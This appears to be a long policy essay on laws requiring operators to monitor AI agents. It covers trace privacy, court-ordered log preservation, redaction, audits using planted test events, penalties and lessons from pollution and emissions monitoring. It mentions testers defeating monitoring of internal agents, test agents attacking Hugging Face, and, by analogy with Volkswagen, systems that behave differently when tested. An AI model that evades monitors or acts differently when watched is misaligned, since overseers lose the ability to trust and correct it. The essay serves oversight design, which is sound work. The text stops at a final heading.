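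However, the ICO does not treat monitoring and privacy as incompatible. It also suggests that organizations may need a separate system to read agents' logs and intervene, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

A precise monitoring law would remove much of the conflict. European data-protection law lets organizations process personal data when this is necessary to meet a legal obligation, and it limits the right to erasure in such cases. The monitoring law should therefore list the fields to log and the retention period, so that a hospital doesn't have to guess whether "keep logs" covers a patient's message. The EU AI Act leaves more doubt because, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page shows, its minimum period for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

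Even a monitor that protects privacy can create a new copy of private data. Kahani and colleagues built a monitor that stops an agent from disclosing the address of a customer who has asked for their data to be erased, but the monitor also records the blocked attempt. If that record includes the address, the company still holds what the customer asked it to delete. The record should contain a reference to the customer instead of the address.

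Health data needs stricter protection, and the ICO warns that agents may infer it even when their task does not require it. For example, the scheduling agent could infer a pregnancy from a series of appointments. An organization must assess the effect on people's privacy before starting any processing likely to put them at high risk. The hospital's assessment should cover the traces as well as the agent.

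Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The scheduling agent probably isn't high-risk, so a monitoring law would need its own duty to inform staff. The Act also lets EU countries keep rules that protect workers better, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

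In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of its elected works council before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Software that records traces showing when each clerk gave an instruction would almost certainly count. The council has no say over matters a statute already settles, but it could still negotiate whatever the monitoring law left open, such as who may read the traces. The law's drafters should allow time for these negotiations, perhaps while organizations prepare their inventories of agents.

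### The order to preserve ChatGPT's outputs

Courts can override an organization's plans to delete its records. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". As the programmer Simon Willison explained, the order covered temporary chats and outputs for paying business customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days.

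According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, from the order. The order also did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never stored their data. OpenAI appealed the order and kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

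The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new data on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved, but not data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving outputs for accounts linked to websites that the news organizations had named.

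On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but considered them adequately protected by the removal of those details, the limited sample size and an existing order governing evidence in the case.

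Ten days later, Judge Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo them and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, 2026). In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organizations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

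Most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to keep had nothing to do with the lawsuit. If someone sued the vendor that stores a hospital's traces, the vendor could likewise have to keep the records of patients who had nothing to do with the case. The hospital's contract should require the vendor to store each customer's traces separately and to tell the hospital about any court order that affects the hospital's traces.

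A monitoring rule would also prevent operators from protecting themselves by storing nothing, as OpenAI's zero-retention customers did. In return, lawmakers could limit the use of these traces in civil cases to claims about what the agent did. Some claimants would lose useful evidence, but a patient harmed by the scheduling agent could still use the traces.

### What an intruder would gain

The hospital may keep its rota, its mail and its patient records in separate systems with separate logins. The traces contain parts of all three, so an intruder who reached the trace store could read those parts without breaking into each system. Any working passwords in the traces would also let the intruder log in to other systems.

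An attacker who copied the traces could also use them to avoid detection, since they show which changes set off an alarm and which clerk approves requests too quickly to have read them. Hash chains reveal tampering but would not reveal this theft, because copying a record leaves its hash unchanged.

The hospital should delete passwords before storing a trace, since an investigator rarely needs the password itself. The *Soei* system filtered records before saving them, and a search of its stored records found no credential-like strings. But the system also left out all prompts, messages, commands and file contents. If Soei had recorded the manufacturer's purchasing agent, the records would not have included the text of the forged quote.

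### Removing names but keeping the evidence

Crude redaction can destroy evidence without protecting anyone. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, built artificial data-processing jobs and planted faults in them, such as returning the wrong customer's records. They then redacted the traces in various ways and tested whether a diagnostic program could still repair the fault and whether an attacker could still identify the customer.

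| Version of the trace | Correct results in 210 faulty runs | Customer singled out in 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based redaction of emails, account keys and similar details | 140 | 225 |
| Deletion of named fields, such as the owner's email | 140 | 221 |
| Consistent pseudonyms within each run | 210 | 0 |

Both kinds of redaction removed the information needed to check whether the records belonged to the customer in the request. But they left traces of the customer's identity elsewhere, such as an encoded email address in a notification. Pseudonyms let the diagnostic program detect that the request concerned one customer and the records belonged to another, without revealing who either was.

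The same method would suit the hospital. If the agent moves the wrong person's appointment, the reviewer would see a request about patient A and a change to patient B. The pseudonyms should be new for each run, because Xu and colleagues found that an attacker could perfectly link traces about the same customer when each customer kept the same pseudonym throughout. The hospital would store the list matching pseudonyms to patients separately.

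Pseudonyms do not make a trace anonymous. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs from any of 15 versions of the trace. A patient with 31 appointments in a year might be just as easy to recognize. Removing certain counts from one version stopped this attack without preventing any repairs. The pseudonym software was also given the format of the identifiers in advance. Details with no fixed format, such as a patient's message about "my job at the lighthouse", would be much harder to disguise.

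How much redaction hinders an investigation also depends on what the investigator needs to find out. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) found that replacing names and contact details with placeholders in conversations between agents barely affected how well researchers could tell which agent had written each passage. Placeholders might therefore be enough to find the faulty agent, but not to check whether it had moved the right patient's appointment.

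### Protecting the full traces

| Remedy | How the hospital could use it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction at capture | Delete passwords, and replace patients' and clerks' names with pseudonyms | Some evidence is lost for good, and unusual details can still identify people |
| Full traces only for flagged runs | Keep only a short index entry for every other run | If the monitor misses a harmful run, most of the evidence is gone |
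| Split keys | Require two officials to open an older trace | Investigations start more slowly |
| Access log | Record who opened which trace, and why | It does little unless someone checks it |
| Short retention with legal holds | Delete traces after 30 days, except those needed for an investigation or lawsuit | Some people discover harm later than that |
| Machine review first | Show staff only the steps that a monitor has flagged | Staff won't see what the monitor misses, and an outside model means sharing the data |

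The hospital should not adopt all of these for its scheduling agent. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels a scan in January, the monitor raises no alarm, and the patient asks about it in June. The hospital would have no full trace under either the flagged-runs policy or the 30-day limit. The grid rule has a similar weakness. Because the agent can change live appointments, the hospital should keep full traces for the twelve months suggested earlier. It could use the cheaper policies for an agent that only searches public guidelines.

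At 500 runs a day, the hospital would hold 182,500 full traces after a year, compared with 15,000 under a 30-day limit. The hospital can reduce the extra risk by encrypting the traces and splitting the key among three people, say the privacy officer, the head of IT security and a senior doctor, so that it takes two of them to open the traces.

One way to do this uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret key is 42, and the line starts at a height of 42 and rises by 5 at each step. The three officials receive its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 47, 52 and 57. Together, the first two can work out that the line rises by 5 at each step and therefore started at 42. The first official alone knows only that the line is at 47 after one step, so it could have started at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

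The monitor would read each trace before the hospital locks it. To respond quickly at night, the person on call could open the latest three months of traces without a second person, giving a reason in the access log. Opening older traces would require two officials. The drawback is that the hospital would need both officials to search older traces for a new kind of attack that the vendor had discovered.

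Legal holds need limits too. Each should specify the runs it covers and have a review date, so that a temporary hold does not become permanent.

If an outside company's model reads the traces, that company also receives patients' data. OpenAI normally deletes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, but stores none under a zero-retention agreement. The hospital should insist on such an agreement for the monitor, or run a downloaded model on its own servers. Having staff read everything instead would expose more private information to them and would probably be impractical. The ICO doubts that organizations will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents effectively, and says they may have to rely on "supervisor agents".

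### The risk of workplace surveillance

A rule written to monitor agents could also give employers a detailed record of the people who use them. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that a pharmacist's managers counted and timed her appointments, then told her to shorten them. The hospital's traces could be enough for a manager to do the same to its doctors. Data may also leave the workplace. Researchers at three US universities found that some common monitoring programs had shared workers' personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

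Many employers already have similar records. Illingworth (2026) explains in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that Microsoft's compliance system can copy employees' Copilot prompts and the answers into a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. He says nobody has yet shown that an employer disciplined someone for what they typed into such a tool, but this is only slightly reassuring, because an employee may never learn what prompted a bad review. Because many employers already have these records, a monitoring law that strictly limits their use could leave some workers better protected than they are now.

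The law could let employers use these traces only to find and correct agents' misbehaviour, protect their systems and deal with legal claims about what an agent did. It could ban employers from using the traces to set pay, measure speed or rank staff, and ban vendors from selling them. European data-protection law already restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, but an explicit ban would be clearer. In countries without such a law, the monitoring rule itself would have to restrict reuse.

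A complete ban on using an agent's records to discipline staff would go too far. A hospital should be able to discipline a clerk who tells the agent to move her friend up the waiting list. The law could make an exception for serious, deliberate misconduct that an employer discovers while investigating an agent. It should not let a manager search a clerk's traces in the hope of finding misconduct.

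Employees also need a way to check that their employer respects the limits. The hospital could require two officials to approve any search for a named employee and let staff representatives inspect the access log. Employment tribunals could refuse to consider evidence that an employer obtained by breaking those limits. In a ten-person accountancy firm, pseudonyms would hide very little because everyone knows which colleague pays the bills, so staff would have to rely almost entirely on the legal limits.

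## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

A regulator can confirm in an afternoon that an operator has installed a monitor for its AI agents. It takes much longer to find out whether the monitor would detect a forged quote and whether anyone would then stop the order. Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside testers spend three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring of their internal agents, and the testers found new weaknesses at both companies, according to METR's list of its publications, *Updates*.

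A safeguard can be in place and still fail most of the time. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. An inspector with a checklist might still have passed every checkpoint, because they had scanners and trained staff.

### Four ways to check a monitor

| Check | What an auditor does at the manufacturer | What it can establish | What it can miss |
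|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect documents | Reads the inventory of agents, the monitoring policy and the reported catch rate | Whether the operator has planned how to comply | Anything the documents leave out |
| Draw random traces | Picks orders from suppliers' invoices and asks for the trace of each | Whether the records are complete | Rare misbehaviour |
| Plant harmless test events | Sends forged quotes from a supplier that the auditor controls | How often the monitor catches this fraud, and how fast someone stops the agent | Other kinds of misbehaviour |
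| Reconstruct a past incident | Asks staff to explain an old fraud from the records alone | Whether the records answer an investigator's questions | Faults that did not affect that incident |

Inspecting documents is cheap and may be all a regulator can justify for a ten-person firm. But an accurate document can still mislead. OpenAI's 99.9% coverage figure, for example, left out the test agents that attacked Hugging Face. An auditor should compare the inventory of agents with login and network records before relying on any coverage figure.

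An auditor who samples traces at random should start from something the agent caused, such as an invoice, and ask the operator for the matching trace. Sampling from the operator's trace store would miss any run that nobody recorded. METR did something similar at OpenAI. It randomly chose 100 messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the action behind each one in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Because most transcripts had small gaps, it had only a little over 90% of the activity itself.

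An auditor can learn little from random traces about how well a monitor catches rare misbehaviour. If two runs in 100,000 are harmful, a random sample of 200 has about a 0.4% chance of including even one. To check the human reviewers, the auditor should instead sample past alarms and see when someone opened each one and what they did about it.

An auditor can measure a monitor's miss rate directly by planting events. Suppose the auditor sends 60 different forged quotes over several months, and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 5%. If the monitor misses one of the 60, that limit rises to about 7.7%. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 tests without a miss. That is too many for one manufacturer, but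 an auditor could spread the tests across a large vendor's customers.

The 60 quotes have to be independent of one another and arrive without warning, some at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. One senior person at the manufacturer should know about the exercise so that nobody calls the police, and the auditor's supplier should cancel any order that gets through. At a hospital, the auditor should use a copy of the appointments system, because an error planted in the live one could hurt a patient.

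The auditor could test whether staff can reconstruct an order's history by giving them an old confirmation number and two days to explain which email led to the order, who approved it and when the first alarm went off. This exercise could help the operator find gaps before a real fraud occurs. METR encountered such gaps in its work at OpenAI. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so METR had to estimate them. The first batch of about 285 transcripts, which came from a search for signs of the intrusion, was also too narrow. METR substantially revised its findings after two more visits.

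A regulator could require documents from every operator above the permissions threshold and use the other checks on vendors, large operators and a random selection of everyone else. Without the random selection, an operator that knows it is too small to be audited would have less reason to keep its monitor working.

### Audits and fines for the electricity grid

NERC can enforce the grid's cybersecurity standards under federal supervision, and FERC can enforce them independently. Six regional organizations do most of the auditing. At least every three years, they visit the companies that balance and control the grid, and they visit others according to risk. Between audits, they can ask a company to certify its own compliance or carry out a spot check.

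Two ratings help determine the penalty. A "violation risk factor" reflects how much harm could result from breaking a requirement, and a "violation severity level" reflects how far the company fell short. FERC approved both sets of ratings for CIP-015-1 together with the standard, so companies know years in advance how seriously regulators will treat each failure. The maximum fine is more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

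Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement with a company it did not name. The settlement was by far the largest for cybersecurity violations at the time, but it covered 127 violations, or about $79,000 each. NERC rated only 13 of the violations as serious on their own, but judged that all 127 together posed a serious risk. The causes it cited included weak involvement by managers and departments that worked in isolation.

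An AI regulator should also judge violations together. An unlisted agent, an out-of-date contact number and an unopened alarm may each look trivial, but together they could mean that nobody can stop a fraud. But the regulator should not copy the secrecy around grid violations. NERC and FERC have kept almost all details of these cases confidential since 2020, because the details could help attackers. That makes it hard for other companies to learn from the failures. An AI regulator could publish what went wrong once the operator has fixed it.

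Whether a fine deters an operator depends partly on how likely the regulator is to catch a breach. In the earlier example, tiered review of 100,000 runs a day cost about $3,250 a day, or $1.2 million a year. If auditors come every three years, an operator that drops the review saves about $3.6 million between visits. The fine has to exceed that amount to remove the gain if auditors always notice, and about $7.1 million if they notice half the time. This calculation leaves out the losses that monitoring prevents, which give many operators a reason to keep monitoring even without a fine.

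### How US securities regulators punished missing records

US securities regulators have imposed much larger penalties for missing records. Brokerage firms must keep their business messages, but many employees discussed business on WhatsApp and in personal texts, which the firms did not record. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted to such failures and agreed to pay $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It paid another $75 million to the US derivatives regulator. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion in total. By late 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

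The SEC only had to show that the firms had failed to keep the messages, not that anyone had lost money or that the messages concealed a fraud. This is a useful precedent for AI agents, because without a trace it may be impossible to prove what an agent did. The SEC also looked where the missing records were likely to be. In the 2022 cases, the firms collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of their staff.

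The penalties changed how firms operate. Many of the firms that settled had to hire consultants to review their policies, and firms across the industry bought tools that record texts and WhatsApp messages. Morgan Stanley reportedly fined some employees more than $1 million each. It is less clear how much employees' habits changed, since a firm that checks only its approved apps will not find messages on other apps.

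Large firms cannot guarantee that their employees will never text a client. In 2024, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, urged the agency to reconsider its approach to these cases. The reasonable-search test suggested earlier for unregistered agents would help a monitoring law avoid demanding a similar guarantee.

### The EU's fines and the staff to impose them

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, an operator that breaks its monitoring duty under Article 26 can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same maximum as for developers of general-purpose models. Giving the authorities misleading information can bring a fine of up to 1% or €7.5 million. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a company with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000 for failing to monitor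 a high-risk agent.

The lower maximum penalty for misleading the authorities is a poor model for a monitoring law. Audits depend on honest answers, so a company should face a higher penalty for lying about a broken monitor than for admitting to one.

The Act also divides enforcement in a way that could confuse operators and regulators. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, national authorities generally enforce the rules on high-risk systems, while the EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. The AI Office also takes over when one company developed both the model and the system built on it. Different regulators could therefore oversee similar triage agents at two hospitals, because one hospital bought its agent from the model's developer and the other from a software firm.

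Authorities learn of breaches from companies' own filings, from outside alerts and from their own investigations. A company's filings may not reveal that a monitor is running but useless, because the company may not know. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident but does not specifically require it to report the results. The Act also does not clearly require operators to carry out the oversight measures that providers must specify. An inspector who found that the hospital had never set up the provider's well-designed stop procedure could still struggle to show a breach.

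Staffing is another constraint. When the European Commission launched the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, who have many tasks besides enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents requires expertise that governments currently struggle to pay for. METR's autumn 2026 assessment of a single company, Anthropic, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Ten inspectors who each worked 44 weeks a year could complete about 16 assessments of that size annually. That would cover the frontier laboratories but not thousands of hospitals and manufacturers, so most operators would need checks that take less work, such as planted events that a regulator runs through the operators' vendors.

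### What outside assessors could see in 2026

Much of what the public knows about monitoring inside frontier laboratories comes from assessments that the companies agreed to. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI chose the period to examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective, which a compliance auditor would probably ask about first.

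METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems or question the main model involved, so they had to ask OpenAI for data and rely partly on its account of how it had selected the data. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. METR reports that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

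Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators during 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but published no objection and made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wrote that evaluators need expertise in how evaluations can go wrong, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

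A day earlier, METR had set out its own approach to risk assessment, which gives an assessor the right to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether the findings depend significantly on the redacted material. This right proved important in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

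METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside readers cannot judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

| Assessment | People and time | Evidence | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Data that OpenAI supplied, and talks with nine researchers | Non-public details, but not the general scope and terms |
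| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report | Three authors, a fairly light review | The internal report only | Any part, or the whole review |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | About two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Non-public details, but not the main conclusions |

Wider access can lead to useful disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same internal data, agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

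All these arrangements depended on the company's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also depended on consent from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR more direct access and editorial independence than in earlier assessments. A monitoring law should let the auditor choose which data to examine, and should give the regulator the full findings. Companies could still redact the public version, provided they explained in it what kind of evidence was missing.

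### The White House Accord and who pays the auditor

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The six are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

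Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had already warned that talk of auditing AI companies was premature. Cotra was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

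This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to auditing a monitor. An auditor can check a company's claim that its monitor covers every agent on a list and caught all 60 planted cases. The Accord's standards for internal controls will be more useful if they require claims like this.

An auditor hired by the company it audits also has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant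 met the pollution standard.

AI auditing differs in many ways from measuring smoke, and few organizations have the skills to do it yet. But a regulator could copy the payment scheme fairly easily by charging companies a levy, assigning the auditors itself and repeating a sample of their tests. METR avoids the conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies it evaluates, but that would be hard to sustain if thousands of operators needed audits.

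### The incentive not to look

Claimants and regulators can use a company's records against it. If the manufacturer's monitor flagged the forged order and nobody responded, the manufacturer may look worse in court than if it had never had a monitor. An operator that tests its monitor and finds that it misses a third of forged quotes has likewise created evidence of the monitor's weakness. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged a similar problem when it proposed that developers disclose more about their models. Developers might avoid discovering risks that they would then have to disclose. METR's suggestions included sharing sensitive findings with government or a trusted intermediary instead of the public.

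Regulators can make it less risky for organizations to look for their own faults by reducing penalties for those they report. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. The SEC has also rewarded self-reporting in its cases over unrecorded messages. In September 2024, it imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported and fixed its own failures and cooperated with the SEC.

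The EU AI Act requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its own breach when they set a fine, but it does not specify how much to reduce the fine. A monitoring law should be more definite, because an engineer who finds a gap has to persuade a manager to report it. A rule like the environmental agency's would suit monitoring well. An operator that found and reported a gap in its coverage would give up the money it had saved on review but pay no further penalty.

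Lawmakers could also require courts to presume, when an operator cannot produce the trace of a run, that the agent did what the victim alleges, unless the operator proves otherwise. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts similarly presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after being ordered to. Those rules compensate individuals, so they would help an injured patient but not a defrauded manufacturer.

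Operators' tests of their monitors may need separate legal protection. US law lets hospitals analyse medical errors confidentially through patient-safety organizations, and largely keeps the analysis, but not the patient's medical record, out of lawsuits. A monitoring law could similarly give test scores to the regulator but keep them out of civil cases, while leaving the traces available to claimants. This would harm some victims, who would lose evidence that an operator knew its monitor was weak. But without protection, many operators would probably test less, and that evidence might never exist.

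The law should also not fine operators merely because a monitor missed something, since every monitor will miss some things. It could instead match the penalty to what the operator did.

| What the auditor finds | Suggested consequence |
|---|---|
| The monitor missed some planted cases, and the operator had reported its weakness | No fine, but a repair and a new test within a set time |
| Agents that a reasonable search would have found are missing from the inventory | A fine that rises with the number of agents and their permissions |
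| Staff repeatedly ignored serious alarms | A large fine, and limits on the agent's permissions until the operator fixes the problem |
| Someone altered traces or lied to the auditor | The largest fine, with penalties for the managers responsible |

Limiting permissions may work better than a fine at a public hospital, where taxpayers and patients would ultimately pay for it. If nobody responds to the scheduling agent's alarms, the regulator could restrict the agent to suggesting appointment changes to a clerk. The hospital would lose most of the agent's benefit until it found someone to answer the alarms.

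## Whether older monitoring mandates reduced harm

A monitoring law can produce better records without making anyone safer. Operators might record their agents' mistakes and never correct them, or they might correct the problems the monitor measures while others get worse. It is too early to tell whether this happens under the grid rule. But governments have long required monitoring of air, trucks, banks and their own computer networks, and some of these mandates have been studied closely enough to tell whether they reduced harm or only improved records.

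### Cleaner air on the days that counted

US counties must keep airborne particles below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits, and the federal government can withhold money for roads. Daily measurement is expensive, so the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure once every six days, on dates it publishes in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare air pollution on the one day in six when it was officially measured with pollution on the other five. Between 2001 and 2013, the air near 1,193 monitoring sites contained 1.6% more particles on unmeasured days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and almost disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

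The monitoring schedule is the likely cause of the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days, because little else follows a six-day calendar. Zou found no gap near sites that measured every day, and the gap closed when a site shut down. Local governments probably played a part, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to do things like drive less. But this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, and Zou could not identify individual polluters. The satellite also passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m.

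Measurement did some good, because polluters seem to have cut emissions on measured days without adding them to other days. But a 1.6% improvement on one day in six averages less than 0.3% across all days. Sites that measured every third day showed no significant overall gap between measured and unmeasured days. Daily measurement would have removed the opportunity to pollute more on unmeasured days, but it would have cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, according to the agency's 1993 figures.

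An operator that reads only some of its agents' traces should therefore choose them at random after the runs have finished. If it always reads Friday's traces, staff can make their risky requests on other days.

Local governments can also avoid recording high pollution by not taking readings when they expect it. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to go offline when officials expected dirty air. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer readings on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the researchers found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

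### Higher readings from China's automatic monitors

In China, local officials whose careers depended partly on air quality could once influence the readings. The government then introduced automatic monitors, which cities switched on at different times. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and after each city's switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

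Pollution is very unlikely to have risen by 35% in each city on the day that city changed its monitoring equipment. If the new readings were correct, the old ones had understated pollution by about a quarter (1 − 1/1.35 = 26%). Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, so better records probably helped some people protect themselves before the air got any cleaner.

China's air became much cleaner over the following years. But the government was also closing coal boilers and setting strict targets for cities, so it is hard to say how much the monitors contributed.

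A regulator should expect recorded incidents to rise when organizations start monitoring their agents. If it treats that rise as evidence that the law is failing, or praises operators that report nothing, it will reward weak monitoring.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines what happened after China assigned private firms to operate its automatic air-monitoring stations. Cities signed more contracts for other work with the firms that measured their air, and pollution dropped around the time of signing. Officials young enough to hope for promotion drove the increase in contracts, while those aged 58 or older showed no such change. This suggests that some cities were buying favourable treatment. A software firm that sells a manufacturer an AI purchasing agent and also runs its monitor has a similar reason to keep the customer happy, so someone else should test the monitor.

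### The same monitors with and without a price on pollution

The best evidence on what makes monitoring reduce harm comes from Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, India. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run with the state's regulator, which ordered 318 coal-burning plants to install devices that continuously measure the particles leaving their chimneys. The researchers then randomly assigned 162 plants to a new emissions market and left 156 under the old rules.

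Under the old rules, a reading from the new device could help an inspector decide which plant to visit, but only a sample taken in person could legally justify a penalty. An earlier randomized trial found that the devices alone did not change emissions.

In the market, each plant needed a permit for every kilogram of particles it emitted. The regulator capped the total, gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them. At the end of each period of four to six weeks, the regulator fined plants 200 rupees for each kilogram not covered by a permit, taking the money from a deposit they had paid in advance. In the first period, the average bid for a permit was about 13 rupees, so complying was far cheaper than paying the fine.

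Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it and held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the experiment, only 66% of plants had met the old standards. The market also reduced the running cost of a given cut in pollution by an estimated 11%, because plants that could cut emissions cheaply made more of the cuts.

However, the market changed several things at once. Its cap turned out to be tighter than the old standards, and the regulator lowered it from 280 tons a month to 170, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from automatic penalties. It covered one city, where most of the plants made textiles, and about a year of trading, which the pandemic interrupted.

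When a plant in the market had a device that stopped reporting, the regulator filled the gap with an assumed level of emissions, which was set higher as more data went missing. Plants in the market therefore had a reason to keep their devices working, and they reported data more consistently than plants outside it.

A law on AI agents should also say in advance what happens if an agent's monitor does badly in a test, such as which permissions the agent automatically loses. The regulator could count missing traces as missed frauds when it calculates the catch rate, so that an operator gains nothing by losing traces.

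### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory tests because the company had programmed them to detect the tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable instruments while driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had software that lowered emissions during official tests.

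Researchers exposed a problem in millions of cars by testing three, because the affected cars ran the same software. Copies of an AI model also run the same software, so a careful check at a few operators can reveal a fault that affects many. But the researchers used their own instruments, and they might never have found the problem if they had relied on data that Volkswagen chose to provide.

In 2017, the EU responded by starting to require a road test in addition to the laboratory test. Later diesel models emitted much less on the road, though manufacturers were also improving their exhaust systems to meet stricter limits. The case supports comparing how AI agents behave in tests and in use, based on records that the developer cannot edit.

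### Fewer hours violations, but no fewer truck crashes

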